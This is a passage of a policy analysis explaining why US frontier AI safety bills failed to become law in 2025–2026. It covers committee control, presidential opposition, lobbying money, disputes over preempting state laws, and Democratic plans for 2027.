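| Outline that never became a bill | Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework (2023); Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate plan (2026) |
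| Introduced, then lapsed in January 2025 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
| Committee approval, then lapsed in January 2025 | Thune and Klobuchar's S. 3312 |
| Introduced before the 2026 election and still pending | S. 2938; FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Warner's S. 5061; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| New text in late 2026 | SAFE AI Act; Schiff's MONITOR Act; Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act |

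Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 transparency bill, S. 3312, got further than any of the others. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the two senators' 2026 plan built on legislation they had got through committee in the previous Congress.

By 6 December, the session after the November election had produced new text but no recorded committee vote on a frontier model bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had turned their November outline into a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In the same week, both chambers held hearings on whether the chipmaker Nvidia's products had reached China.

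### How rarely bills pass

Members of the 118th Congress introduced roughly 16,500 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 became law, or about 1.7 per cent. Six frontier model bills had reached that stage by the 2026 election. If each had the average chance, and their fates were unrelated, the probability of at least one becoming law was

1 − (1 − 0.017)^6 ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten. The average is only a rough guide. It includes bills that name post offices, which pass easily, and bills whose sponsors never expected a vote. It also misses text that Congress passes inside a larger bill.

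Lack of support readily explains why a bill like S. 2938 failed. In late 2025 the U.S. Congress listing showed one co-sponsor, a Democrat, so Hawley had no Republican co-sponsors. It is harder to explain why the Senate plan of 2026 has not become law, because the majority leader, the chair of the relevant committee and a senior Democrat all said they wanted a bill.

### An AI law that did pass

Two of those three senators, Cruz and Klobuchar, had recently gotten another bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed into law. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

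The Take It Down Act addressed a harm that was already happening, and teenage victims could describe it to lawmakers. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the removal rule, so Congress did not have to create an office or agree on who should run it. The Act did not require states to give up their own laws on nonconsensual intimate images. Meta and other large platforms supported it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Civil liberties groups warned that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful posts removed, but very few members voted no.

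Even this bill needed two attempts, because the Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024 but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Frontier model bills had almost none of these advantages. They were meant to prevent disasters that had not happened, usually through a new office, and several would have displaced state laws.

House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported. The House usually passes uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, which is how it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A more divisive bill normally needs the leadership to set aside floor time. The FRONTIER Act would probably have needed that time, but Speaker Mike Johnson did not think AI companies needed new rules.

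### The slow start in 2023 and 2024

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began by gathering advice from executives, researchers and advocates in nine closed forums between September and December 2023. He and three colleagues published a roadmap on 15 May 2024. Jalonick (2024) reported that they recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and place safeguards around it. The roadmap left the drafting of bills to committees, which had less than eight months before the Congress ended.

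Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer made a "consequential mistake" by doing so much of this work in private. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that had objected to the private meetings in June 2023. Open hearings would have given committees a public record to draft from and shown voters what each company was asking for.

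Thune and Klobuchar introduced S. 3312 while the forums were still under way, and the Commerce Committee approved several AI bills in 2024 under its Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell. She later said that seven bills her committee had approved "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

The Future of AI Innovation Act lapsed even though it had bipartisan support and placed no safety duties on developers. It would mainly have promoted research and given the government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a basis in law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* names seven senators as the bill's leaders, of whom four were Democrats or independents and three were Republicans. Its sponsors had to reintroduce it in early 2026, as Senator Hickenlooper's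 office announced in *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026).

A faster roadmap might therefore have led to more committee approvals but still no law. The slow start also does little to explain why no bill became law in the next Congress, when the full text of S. 2938 was available for more than a year.

### Committee control

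From January 2025 Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and decided which of its bills got a markup. He published his own AI framework less than three weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. One of its aims was to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation" (Roll Call, 2025). He objected to federal rules as well as state ones. After questioning Altman and three other witnesses in May 2025, Cruz said they had all agreed that a heavy-handed approach would be disastrous at either the state or the federal level (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

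Hawley told a Raw Story reporter that his bill was "pretty modest." The article, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, described Cruz and Trump as content to let AI companies police themselves.

Cruz's control of the committee is the simplest explanation for what happened to S. 2938, but it explains the other proposals less well. The FRONTIER Act was pending in two House committees, where he had no power, and the bills that stalled in late 2024 had already cleared his committee when Cantwell led it. By September 2026 he was helping to write a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, so he no longer opposed every federal restriction.

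A committee chair can't block a bill completely, because the majority leader can use Senate rules to place it on the calendar for a floor vote without committee approval. Thune could have done this for S. 2938, but he would have needed floor time and 60 votes, and would have had to overrule a chair from his own party.

### The White House and voluntary promises

President Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, then required reports from frontier developers through his October executive order. These steps may have made legislation seem less urgent. But senators also had a reason to legislate, because a later president could revoke the order, as Trump did.

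Trump openly opposed new restrictions. In September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Speaker Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call reported both men's comments.

A president's opposition can stop a bill well before a veto, because members of his party see little point in casting a difficult vote for a bill he may not sign. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, even though the warnings were leading the news. Thom Tillis did reject the word "hoax", but he was retiring and did not have to worry about a primary challenge. Even he wanted the industry to draft its own rules first, with Congress perhaps writing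 some of them into law.

Trump did support some AI legislation. He had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and wanted a federal law that would override state rules. His administration was also restricting some models on its own authority. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy, arguing that its current approach created uncertainty for companies and national security (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026)). Hawley welcomed the informal testing under way but wanted "a little more process around it". Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

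The White House seems to have wanted to keep its discretion more than it wanted to leave the industry alone. Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would have given him an emergency power, but also required written findings and allowed companies to go to court.

The voluntary accord between Trump and six companies probably came too late to have stalled the Senate talks. They signed it on 29 September (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), the same day that Everett and Gold reported the talks were at a standstill. Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House, so some Republicans may have preferred to wait for the result. But the negotiators blamed the standstill on a lack of agreement between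 the parties.

The accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, could matter more in 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called it nonbinding and reported that officials and company leaders had agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. Besides hiring an external auditor, each company must set up an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December, and Stan reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines. If they comply, opponents of legislation will argue that voluntary promises work. A missed deadline would weaken the opponents' case, particularly if nobody outside the White House could find out why.

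### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total of $260,000. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though this covered all its federal lobbying, including on antitrust and children's safety.

Campaign spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates), raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other politicians could see that writing a frontier safety law might bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

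Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, but it is enough to matter in several House races.

This money is hard to link to the fate of any one bill. Leading the Future wanted Congress to pass a national AI law that would override state ones, so if Congress had done what it wanted, a bill would have passed. The industry had also lost badly in July 2025, when the Senate removed the moratorium on state laws. Company positions kept changing too. In early December 2026, Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future, according to Hashim and colleagues. Money probably made strict bills harder to pass, but it does not explain why Congress failed to pass even a weak one.

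### The price of sixty votes

Republicans held 53 Senate seats in the 119th Congress, so they needed at least seven votes from the Democratic side to pass an ordinary bill. Cruz and many other Republicans wanted a federal AI bill to override state laws. Most Democrats would consider this only in return for strong federal rules, but stronger rules were likely to reduce Republican support.

Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to replace state laws. The coalition letter that ARI published in September demanded government-written standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar planned to override state laws, so their bill would not have met the last demand. Some of the groups that most wanted a federal law were therefore asking the Senate to reject a central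 part of the only plan that the majority leader supported.

Privacy bills had already failed in much the same way. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden much of California's privacy law, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected. The full House never voted on it.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft seems to have been an attempt to avoid earlier obstacles. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister, which suggested that the draft's focus on large developers and its temporary preemption might help it do so. These features did not overcome the opposition. The Washington Examiner called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry groups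 opposed it too.

The later versions of the FRONTIER Act provide better evidence for the view that Republican support depended on preemption. The July bill displaced some state duties and had three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte. Trahan's revised version lets states exceed the federal rules, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. He may have other objections, since the revisions also give the government more power over evaluators. Representative Celeste Maloy is an exception, as a Republican who sponsors the SAFE AI Act even though it leaves stricter state laws in place.

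Supporters of regulation also kept producing rival plans. On 7 October, the day Cantwell published her outline, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Competing bills can improve each other, as the FRONTIER Act's revisions suggest, but they also make it easier for a senator to support regulation in general while opposing every bill that might pass.

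This disagreement over what to trade for preemption best explains why the Senate plan failed, since it remained even when the floor leader, the committee chair and the leading Democratic negotiator all wanted a deal. Trump's opposition made the disagreement worse by giving Republicans less reason to compromise.

### The Senate talks in the summer and autumn of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in July did not lead to a Senate markup, and Cruz cancelled the one he had planned before the August recess. Pressure increased in September after more warnings from people inside the industry. Senator Gallego's office wrote in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and warned of a rush to build AI that could improve itself. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026)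 reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year.

On 15 September Thune called the plan the "right approach" but wondered whether it would make any progress "with everything going on right now". John Barrasso, the Republican whip, who counts his party's votes, did not expect a vote, citing the short time available and other priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate proposals, from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley, with no timetable for a vote on any of them.

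John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would have required a kill switch controlled by the company rather than the government. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but it also did not become law. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably during the lame-duck session too.

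The incidents and warnings made more senators want to act, or at least to be seen acting, but did not bring the two sides closer to agreeing on terms. They may even have made a compromise harder. The ARI letter cited the summer's multi-agent incidents and whistleblower accounts as reasons to insist on binding standards, while Johnson and Trump responded that the danger was exaggerated.

The election calendar seems to have been a secondary cause. It allowed little time for long negotiations, especially with members leaving Washington to campaign, but Cruz had not ruled out a markup after the election. If the two parties had agreed on a text, they could have passed it then, perhaps as part of a larger bill.

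### What changes in 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January and can schedule hearings, markups and votes that Republican leaders did not, but they will still need Republican help to make law. In a letter on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). With 56, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, vetoed a bill, they would need eleven Republican senators and two thirds of the House to override him.

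The new majority will have stronger bills to start from. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strictest of the three leading proposals. Under the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

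Most of these duties would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, most duties would start in September 2028, two months before the presidential election. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws. Overriding them was the main thing Republicans stood to gain from earlier proposals and the main reason Democrats objected.

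Senate Democrats have not settled which committee should handle AI policy. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate it, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders to set one up at the start of the new Congress. Hickenlooper repeated the idea in a November letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He also asked for a "day-one plan" that included support for third-party evaluators and rules on cyber and biological risks. Senate Democrats were debating how best to act quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

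Van Hollen replied with a three-step plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, create a joint committee with the House, and give current committees a larger role in overseeing the industry. He favours compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for the risks they create.

AI bills are spread over many committees. The Senate sent S. 2938 to Commerce and the AI LEAD Act to Judiciary, while Senator Warner works on AI from the Intelligence Committee. A single committee could build expert staff and reconcile the competing bills, but its usefulness would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor. The Senate Intelligence Committee is a select committee with that power, while the House select committee on competition with China can only investigate and recommend. Existing joint committees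 generally cannot send bills to the floor either.

A new committee would need a resolution to create it, members, money and staff. Cantwell could reasonably object to losing control of bills that the Commerce Committee now handles. Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could "complement" the existing ones, which would avoid some of that conflict. It would be quickest for Commerce to mark up a frontier bill early in 2027 while a select committee investigated incidents and prepared later amendments. If Democrats waited for a new committee to write the first bill, they could lose months of a two-year Congress.
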